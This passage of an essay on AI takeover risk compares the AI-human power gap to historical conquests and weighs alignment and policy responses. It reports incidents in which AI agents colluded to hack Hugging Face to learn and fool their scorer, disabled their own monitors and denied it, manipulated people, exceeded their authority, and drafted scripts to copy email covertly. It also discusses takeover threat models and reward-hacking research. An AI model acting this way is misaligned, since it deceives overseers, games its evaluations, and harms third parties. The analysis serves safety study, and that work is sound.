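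The ability to copy AI systems mostly increases the danger. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, which share its strengths and may cooperate more easily than Pizarro's and Almagro's followers did. If the model has good values, every copy may have them, but the copies could also all share a flaw. People can also use copies to watch for misbehaviour, though a copy may have the same blind spots as the system it watches.

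Finally, the power gap may become larger than any in history, and resistance would then no longer protect people. As in the settler model, further capability would matter mainly by changing what the AI could gain by harming people and what it could get without harming them. The findings about muskets and treaties can't show which change would be larger, because in those cases resistance could still hurt the stronger side.

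No past case combines a huge power gap with a weaker side that could negotiate. Conquered people could negotiate, but the gap between them and their conquerors was small compared with the one between humans and ants. Other animals face a huge gap but can't negotiate. Combining findings from the two kinds of case is reasonable, but the result is still a guess about a situation nobody has observed.

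### The attack on Hugging Face

Some direct evidence comes from AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence. In July 2026, AI *agents* (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them a test of hacking skill in separate environments, where they weren't supposed to communicate. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way.

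Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to work out the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had reached it. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had at first assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers.

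An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found the following reasons in their reasoning, with most agents giving several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
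| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system did this sorting, and METR had no time to check it carefully. The second row shows why OpenAI's first account, that the agents went to steal solutions, persists. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats it, and Russell said something similar in November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score, and none of the reasons in the table is a wish to hurt Hugging Face. This supports the view that an AI can do serious harm without hostility.

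Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but no agent alerted a human. One refused to take part, another kept going but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third blocked a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked system. These agents held back when they had little to lose by it, as a party does when it minds a harm slightly but accepts it. More often, the agents' doubts didn't change what they did. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

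Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which wanting a better score doesn't explain. Cotra calls this "peer altruism" and considers it one of the most surprising findings. Most of the agents' behaviour, including their communication and concealment, fits a suggestion by a reader of her essay that they may just have been trying very hard to complete the task, but this doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own chance of success. OpenAI had trained some agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it, though METR did not investigate this. The agents often acted as if other agents' success mattered and Hugging Face's losses mattered little, a distinction similar to the one Hongi's people drew between kin and strangers.

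METR's investigation has serious limits. It covered one week in detail, and about 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased model. METR used AI systems to read records too long for people to read, and those systems ran on the other model involved in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but METR can't rule out that its AI analysts missed better-hidden cases. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

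### Other incidents in 2026

Several other incidents look like harm from carelessness or ignorance. In February, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it started deleting them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the instruction to wait had apparently dropped out of the model's working memory. The article also describes an October study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon that included thousands of test runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them.

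In July, an Anthropic model told to take random actions on web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited submitting anything destructive but didn't mention filling in forms, according to *AI извън контрол* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Another Anthropic model deleted records at a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's. These cases are closer to the accidental introduction of a harmful species than to a conquest. They also weaken the advantage of acting first, because people can correct only what they notice, and Anthropic learned of the false tip more than two months later.

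In an October experiment, Trajectory Labs researchers gave agents an impossible task and told them repeatedly never to stop. The agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential information. This account comes from a second-hand report, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm which models took part. If the account is right, pressure to finish the task was enough to make the agents probe the site, even though no one had told them to attack anything.

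Some behaviour is harder to explain as persistence. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to manipulate people to get results. Hindustan Times counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by one Anthropic model. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) also describes unauthorised actions online. Manipulation can still serve a task. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, including one in which an agent removed its "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This may also have served a task, but the phrase at least raises the possibility that the agent treated human control itself as an obstacle.

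In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. One had treated an instruction not to send chat messages as permission to turn off security alerts. The other removed its monitor while copying code and then denied it, although Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?* reports that the agent had acknowledged the removal in its reasoning. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company also said publicly that it had no satisfying explanation and was still investigating whether the models tend to evade monitoring.

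A case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits the task explanation least well. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of safety training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, has recorded more than 1,600 reported incidents in 2026, according to Mint. The rate reached 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above March's peak of 10.5. More people were using agents and looking for incidents, so the totals can't show whether the systems' values were getting worse. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training had produced them. Developers would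 need to correct an agent that works too hard at its task differently from one that tries to escape control, and such investigations could help tell the two apart.

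## How close an AI's values would have to be to ours

If values caused the harm in past encounters, developers should put alignment first, and they need to know how much alignment is enough. The settler model suggests very little could be enough, because the threshold of care, (G − C)/L, falls towards zero when the stronger party gains almost nothing by doing harm. Some researchers think a superintelligence would gain that little from harming people, so even faint concern for them might protect them. Others think the concern would also have to be of exactly the right kind, and that achieving this would be nearly as hard as achieving full alignment.

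### The price of sparing humanity

In 2023, Nate Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain what an AI that was completely indifferent to people would do. Living things contain energy it could use. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched anyone. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them could be easier than guarding against a rival.

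Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, objected in the comments that Soares hadn't said how much the AI would gain by not sparing people. He guesses between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, since keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's industrial expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on many things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well. With so little to gain, even a faint wish to help or harm people would matter more to the AI than the resources.

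In a comment on another of Soares's essays that year, Christiano argued that a faint preference in people's favour is fairly likely. Humans are the only intelligent minds available for comparison, and he thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Humans evolved this kindness without anyone trying to produce it. Such a faint preference would hardly affect an AI's performance, so training would put little pressure on the AI to lose it. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, mainly because AIs might fight each other for resources or kill people to make the takeover easier.

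The history of whaling fits Christiano's view that people spare weaker creatures when they have to give up little to do so. Humans are only one species, though, so this is weak evidence about minds in general.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that we aren't safe just because an AI would give up little by sparing us. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would deprive an AI of about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. This fairly answers anyone who relies only on how little the AI would lose. But humanity would be asking to keep sunlight it already depends on, and few rich people would kill a stranger for $77. They hold back partly because of the law and partly because they care a little, so the question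 is still whether an AI would care at all.

An AI that cares a little about us may also refuse to give up even a small share of its resources for us. Someone who gives 1% of their income to charity gives more as they get richer, while someone who would pay at most $5 to save a tree may still refuse to pay $6 after winning the lottery. Suppose an AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare Earth. It might do so if it thinks like the charity donor, but it might not if it thinks like the tree lover, because one more galaxy could be worth a great deal to it however many it already has. How much an AI would have to care about us therefore depends on how much it would gain by not sparing Earth, even if that gain is a small fraction of what it has.

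Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) roughly estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive would fail anyway. Competition between AIs might rule out the delay needed to spare people, or an AI might never get round to something so unimportant to it, as often happens in human organisations. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want people dead, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

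He calls these low-effort notes on a speculative topic. The result depends heavily on the 85%, which nobody can measure. One reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

### Caring in the right way

Soares accepts that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they want in precisely the right way. But he thinks most ways of caring about what people want would turn out badly. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of his and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, gives examples. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s forever. It might give all animals almost equal weight and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous. Or it might keep people alive but change them to suit its taste,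 just as people who love nature might still want to rid it of the cruellest parasites.

Christiano thinks this makes ordinary helpfulness sound stranger than it is. Someone who wanted to help a weaker creature that could talk would ask what it wanted, and would try something else if the creature hated the plan. Soares replied that people can agree to every step of a process and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange made Soares somewhat more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them to suit its preferences.

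Much of this disagreement is about whether the AI would give people a veto. An AI that cares about people's welfare, as it understands welfare, can override every objection for their own good. Sepúlveda gave much the same justification for the Spanish conquest. An AI that gives weight to the objections themselves has a reason to stop when people say no. Giving weight to objections is a much simpler aim than the whole of human values, though a superintelligence might be able to talk people into saying yes.

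People might also survive but have little say in how the world is run. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing could give AI systems about as much concern for humanity as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them took very few resources and carried no risk, but they probably wouldn't let the octopuses run the world.

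### A goal with something left out

Christiano and Soares disagree about what a tiny amount of concern would do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines what happens when an AI gives no weight at all to some of the things people value. In their model, the world has several features that compete for limited resources, and people are better off with more of any of them. The AI's goal includes only some of these features, and the AI keeps improving its score on that goal.

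If an AI's goal leaves out a feature, the resources that maintain it could always go towards a feature the goal includes. Moving them raises the AI's score, and the loss doesn't lower it, so the AI keeps moving them until the omitted feature reaches its lowest possible level. If there is no lowest level, the feature can keep falling forever. People's overall welfare can also fall without limit, but only if the losses eventually outgrow the gains. This can happen when people care less about each additional unit of something they have plenty of, and more about each unit of something that is running out.

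Suppose an AI runs a farm and its only goal is to produce food. Each unit of food adds a unit of pollution to the river. People value each unit of food at 10, while the harm from pollution grows with the square of the amount.

| Extra food | Pollution | AI's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 − 25 = 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 − 400 = −200 |
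| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000 |

The AI has the same goal in every row, but it does people a lot of good when it can produce only five units of food and enormous harm when it can produce 100. People who tested the weaker version would have no reason to complain about its values.

A little concern for the river wouldn't help much. If the AI values food as people do but gives pollution only a fraction w of the weight they give it, it stops producing food at 5/w units. If it gives pollution half the weight people do, it stops at 10 units and leaves them no better off than before. If it gives pollution a hundredth of the weight, it stops at 500 units, where people's welfare is −245,000. The AI would have to care far more here than in Christiano's case, because protecting the river conflicts with producing every additional unit of food, while he estimates that sparing humanity takes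 a single small sacrifice. How much an AI would have to care therefore depends on how often its goals conflict with people's interests.

The model is deliberately simple. Most real losses have a limit (a river can't get any worse once it is dead), although for humanity that limit could be extinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that people can do better if they keep revising the goal while the AI works, or if the goal discourages the AI from changing things the goal doesn't mention. Their result is a warning against leaving a powerful system to pursue a fixed, incomplete goal, but it doesn't show that every imperfect goal leads to disaster.

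Later experiments found milder versions of the same pattern. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2022 that more capable AIs often scored higher on a faulty goal and lower on the intended one. In a traffic simulation, for example, the faulty goal rewarded a high average speed instead of short journeys. A larger neural network learned to stop cars from joining a motorway so that the cars already on it could go faster.

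The same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI optimised language models against an imperfect measure of good answers. They used another model in place of human judges, and its scores for the answers rose at first and then fell. Results were better when the imperfect measure was a larger model trained on more data, so developers can reduce the problem. In a limited comparison, larger language models didn't exploit the measure noticeably more than smaller ones, which counts against the idea that greater capability always makes the problem worse.

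### More ways to take over

An AI may also have a reason to take power from people if power would help it achieve its goal. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what such an AI would have to weigh: how well it would do without a takeover, how much it would like the world after a successful one, its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and its *inhibitions*, meaning how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. The AI must also care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to help. If it only has to fetch coffee in the next five minutes, it gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

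The next table uses invented numbers to show how these factors interact. A successful takeover is worth 100 to each AI and a failed one is worth 0. The figures in brackets show what an attempt is worth, and each AI attempts a takeover if that is worth more to it than its best peaceful alternative.

| AI | Best peaceful alternative | 40% chance, only by lying | 80% chance, only by lying | 99% chance, with or without lying |
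|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 50 | holds back (40) | attempts it (80) | attempts it (99) |
| Dislikes lying, at a cost of 60 | 50 | holds back (16) | holds back (32) | attempts it (99) |
| Content | 95 | holds back (40) | holds back (80) | attempts it (99) |

Each AI's values stay the same across the columns, but the number that attempt a takeover rises from none on the left to all three on the right. The AI that dislikes lying is just as honest in the last column, but it has found a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI danger relies on this situation, in which takeover is so easy, and possible in so many ways, that an AI can get around almost any inhibition and hardly needs to worry about failure.

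Weaker AIs therefore don't need such good values. They might not try to take over because they are fairly content, or because they dislike the few methods open to them, and Carlsmith thinks even rough training might achieve that. He hopes such systems could then help people make stronger ones safe. A reader of his essay objected that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, because an AI could get rich through lawful work and trade. On this view, the best peaceful alternative could be worth nearly 100. That might be true, but only while people keep their agreements with the AI and it has no easier way to get what it wants.

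In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes changing several of these factors at once by training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and letting people sign credible contracts with them. If the content AI stood to lose 1,000 by failing, an attempt with a 99% chance of success would be worth only 89 and the AI would hold back. With a 99.9% chance, it would be worth 98.9 and the AI would go ahead. Risk aversion therefore makes people safer from a fairly powerful AI, but gives them little protection from one that is almost certain to win.

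### Respecting boundaries

A more durable safeguard would be an AI that objected to taking over by any route. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that such an AI needn't want the same things as humans. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips and would turn people into them. Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could be just as deadly with enough power, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness. Some people are total utilitarians, so an AI could share their values and still kill everyone.

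He then imagines a group of people who mainly want to make paperclips with their own money. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and fill their garages with boxes of paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector. In his view, niceness means giving some weight to what others want because they want it, and respecting the boundaries that let people with different aims live side by side. He stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be like this.

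If he is right, asking how close an AI's values are to ours may be misleading. An AI that loves paperclips but won't take anything without consent could be a better neighbour than one that shares nearly all of our goals but feels entitled to impose them. William Penn wanted to settle the Lenape's land, but for many years he bought it from them instead of taking it.

The Lenape's later history also shows how boundaries can fail. In the Walking Purchase, Penn's son took a large area of their land without fighting and with the appearance of their consent. A superintelligence could probably find many such loopholes, much as the AI that dislikes lying found an honest way to gain power. Carlsmith admits it is hard to say when something becomes someone's property. Nobody owns the sun's light, for instance, so an AI could collect all of it while respecting every property right on Earth.

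Boundaries also have exceptions. Carlsmith accepts that people may cross a border to stop genocide or enter a home to stop child abuse. Sepúlveda used the same kind of reason when he argued that war would save the victims of human sacrifice. An AI that cared about animals might conclude from factory farms that humans had lost their right to be left alone.

### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI systems to care about people, not just leave them alone. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he said developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He argued that people won't be able to keep much smarter systems submissive, and that the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He expects that a system with maternal instincts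 wouldn't want to remove them, because it wouldn't want people to die, but he said he didn't know how to build such a system.

Mothers' care for newborns is the best evidence that an enormous power gap can be safe for the weaker side. A newborn can't fight, bargain or leave, yet most mothers give up a great deal for it. In the settler model's terms, their weight of care is high enough to protect the baby even when this requires large sacrifices. The tiny amount of kindness Christiano describes would do much less for humanity.

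But this bond evolved over millions of years because mothers whose babies survived left more descendants. An AI gains nothing comparable when humans survive. Developers can reward an AI for behaving as if it cares, which may or may not make it care. Adoption shows that parents can love a child who doesn't carry their genes, so the bond is more flexible than its origin suggests.

That flexibility also lets the instinct attach to the wrong target. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, partly because its rapid calls sound like a whole brood. An AI that had learned to look after whatever shows signs of human happiness might likewise prefer something that shows those signs more strongly than people do. Maternal care has limits too. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has described mothers with too little food or help abandoning their newborns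 in many societies.

Parents also control their children. They decide where a child lives, what it eats and when it goes to bed, and a baby can demand attention but can't overrule them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that she disagreed with Hinton's framing and wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Parents' power normally shrinks as their children grow up, but an AI's power over people might keep growing, and the maternal model includes no point at which the AI should give up that power.

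### Instilling values and checking them

Researchers disagree about how much progress developers have made on any of this. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes describes one side as Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a rogue superintelligence that isn't even slightly nice unless someone invents a new technique. He puts almost everyone who works on or studies language models on the other side. Many of them also worry about scheming AIs, but they expect the trouble to come from competition, careless programmers or people with bad intentions.

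Training can change behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported the results of teaching two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against acting covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

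Developers have also had some success at finding bad motives. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which couldn't examine the model's internals or training data, did not. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and a flaw that researchers plant on purpose may be easier to recognise than one that nobody intended.

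Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. Its motives may lead it to behave kindly in training but very differently once it has more options, as the farming AI did. Good behaviour in tests can't rule this out, because nobody can safely test what a system would do with the power to take over.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests a way round this problem, in which developers may not need to align a superintelligence themselves. They could build AI systems that are like the most trustworthy and competent people alive, and direct those systems to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Researchers would then need to test whether the systems are as reliable as such people, which they have a much better chance of doing than testing how an AI would behave with godlike power.

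Even ordinary reliability seems hard to achieve. Agents exceeded their authority in about a fifth of the runs in the Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon study. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Keeping to an assigned task is a basic form of respect for boundaries, so such a failure matters even if a model is overeager rather than badly motivated.

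If the report is right, the tests were useful because they revealed a problem before the public could use the model. OpenAI would have learned less from a pass, since a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

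## What limiting the capability gap would and would not prevent

If developers can't tell what a system would do with the power to take over, they could avoid giving any system that much power. People who think the power gap caused most of the harm in past encounters would naturally favor the same policy. Companies and governments could narrow the gap by limiting what AI systems can do or by making people more capable. They could also leave the gap as it is and use laws and institutions to penalize harm.

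In the settler model, each of these measures increases what the settler would lose by doing harm. The indifferent settler takes the valley because it is worth 10 to him and the inhabitants can make him lose only 2. Even without caring about them, he would leave them alone if he had never acquired his better weapons, if they had weapons as good as his, or if a court was certain to fine him 8 or more.

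### Holding back AI systems

The most sweeping proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and more than 71,000 people have since signed.

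The ban on superintelligence would not restrict weaker systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it as a ban on actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and he expected any reasonable version to have little effect on AI development for the next few years (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that goes further and outlaws superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

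In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter therefore doesn't limit anything by itself. But a slowdown would need ways to check who is training what, and governments can't build those quickly.

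In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the training of models without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments if it can be verified.

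In a second essay on 30 November, he proposed legislation along these lines and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by then, and that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow.

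OpenAI has also paused training. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, after another agent escaped from a training environment, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Each pause followed a particular failure, and neither set a limit on how capable OpenAI's models could become. Both companies have also kept releasing leading models. Anthropic released two in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

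### A speed limit and a ceiling

The most precise part of Amodei's proposed law is a waiting period. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model, and each model helps to build the next. A 90-day wait raises the total to 210 days, which is 75% longer. If AI systems become so good at research that they can build a successor in 10 days, the same wait raises the total to 100 days, which is ten times as long. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when people most need time to check it. However good the systems get, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow about 26.

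A company could get round part of this by doing its research with the previous model while it holds back the new one. It could also improve its models in many small steps, if the rule applied only to large steps.

A speed limit alone also wouldn't cap the power gap, since after enough generations AI would be as far ahead of people as it would have been without the rule. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling instead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Few people in the industry have argued as directly against the power gap itself. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something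 vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

One proposal is to measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity also describes a single model, while the power gap depends on the resources it can use, including copies of itself. About 700 copies of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a limit on perplexity would be the same however many copies were running.

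The proposal also has larger gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Amodei does want authorities to have the power to block training and release. But as of early December 2026, both companies had set the limits in force themselves and could drop them.

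### Strengthening people

The Musket Wars became less one-sided once every tribe had muskets, so people might do better to catch up than to hold AI back. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software with fewer security holes. These make it harder for anyone, including people who misuse AI, to do harm, and they are useful even if the worst fears about AI are wrong. Amodei's slowdown would give people more time to put them in place.

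The other version is to spread capable AI itself, so that no company or government has a monopoly. In July 2026, a group signed a statement defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic didn't sign. In its reply, Amodei warned that such models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on them (Willison, 2026).

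The danger depends on how many people have access to a model and how much harm one of them can do with it. Suppose a model would let a single person start a deadly epidemic, and each user has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. If 10,000 people have the model, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 1% a year. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%. Having many more law-abiding users doesn't offset this risk, because one epidemic can harm many of them at once. Wide access looks much better where defence is easy and quick, as when a model finds and repairs flaws in software.

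Even if everyone survived this stage, people would reach parity with each other but not necessarily with AI. A tribe that bought muskets became stronger because a musket has no aims of its own. People who rely on AI systems for protection against other AI systems become stronger only if their own systems keep acting in their interests. That depends on alignment, the problem that strengthening people was supposed to avoid. Using systems from several developers would reduce the risk that they all fail together, although systems trained on much the same text might still share a weakness.

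People could in principle become more capable, perhaps with implants or drugs that improve thinking. But human brains would have to keep up with software that developers can copy and replace within months. People might match somewhat better systems for a while, but it is very hard to see how they could keep pace with a superintelligence.

### Law instead of shared values

People already live safely among strangers who are much stronger than they are and don't love them. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that this is mostly because of law. He wrote that someone who had to move to another country would look for one where people wanted their skills, sold things they liked at low prices, and didn't rob or kill them, rather than compare answers to surveys about values. He thinks we should judge future robots the same way.

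As long as robots aren't vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be productive and law-abiding. He compares humanity at a later stage, when people have few skills to offer, to a retired person choosing where to live. Retired people can live well on their savings if others respect their property. He expects robots to respect human property if they keep peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves, because robots would have a stake in preserving that law.

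The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that AI systems with goals of their own would fear being switched off or retrained, and people would fear that the systems might resist, so each side would have a reason to strike first. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides would gain more from continuing to trade than from attacking. They think this would be more reliable than a promise to treat AI systems kindly, because people would profit from keeping their side of the bargain.

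The next table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Each figure is what the outcome is worth to the AI. In the first two rows, people face the same choices with the same payoffs.

| Situation | Both keep the peace | Only the AI attacks | Only people attack | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rights for AI | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rights and trade | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rights and trade, very large gap | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

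Without rights, the AI does better by attacking, no matter what people do. With rights and trade, the AI does best by keeping the peace if it expects people to do the same. If it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, so the rights have to be credible. In the last row, trade is less valuable because AI systems can do nearly all the work people used to do, and people can barely resist. The AI again does better by attacking, no matter what people do.

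So the argument seems to work for AI systems roughly equal to people, but to fail for a superintelligence. Rights might even make it fail sooner, because a system that can own property can use its income to buy computing power and influence.

Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss, since robots might need the law to deal with each other even when they no longer needed people. But property law kept working for most United States citizens while the country took land from the Cherokee. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, and Georgia ignored the ruling. A legal system can evidently survive while failing to protect one weak group, if the people who run it don't expect to be next. Young people have reasons to protect old people's savings that AI systems wouldn't share, because they expect to be old themselves and many of them love someone who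 is.

Hanson's argument would be stronger in a world of many separate AI systems, each worried about the others. The weaker ones might defend human property to protect their own. The argument would fail if one system came to dominate, or if the strongest systems trusted each other enough not to need courts.

The settler model shows the general difficulty. However high the fine, a court can't cost the settler more than it costs him to get rid of the court. A fine of 8 stops him if he is certain to pay it, and if he has only a 10% chance of paying, the fine must be 80. But if he can drive out the judges at a cost of 3, he will do that instead and still gain 5 from taking the valley.

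Law is still very useful before anyone builds such a system. Courts can punish AI companies, which have money to lose and staff who can go to prison. Amodei argues that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it has followed every safety rule.

### The costs of holding back

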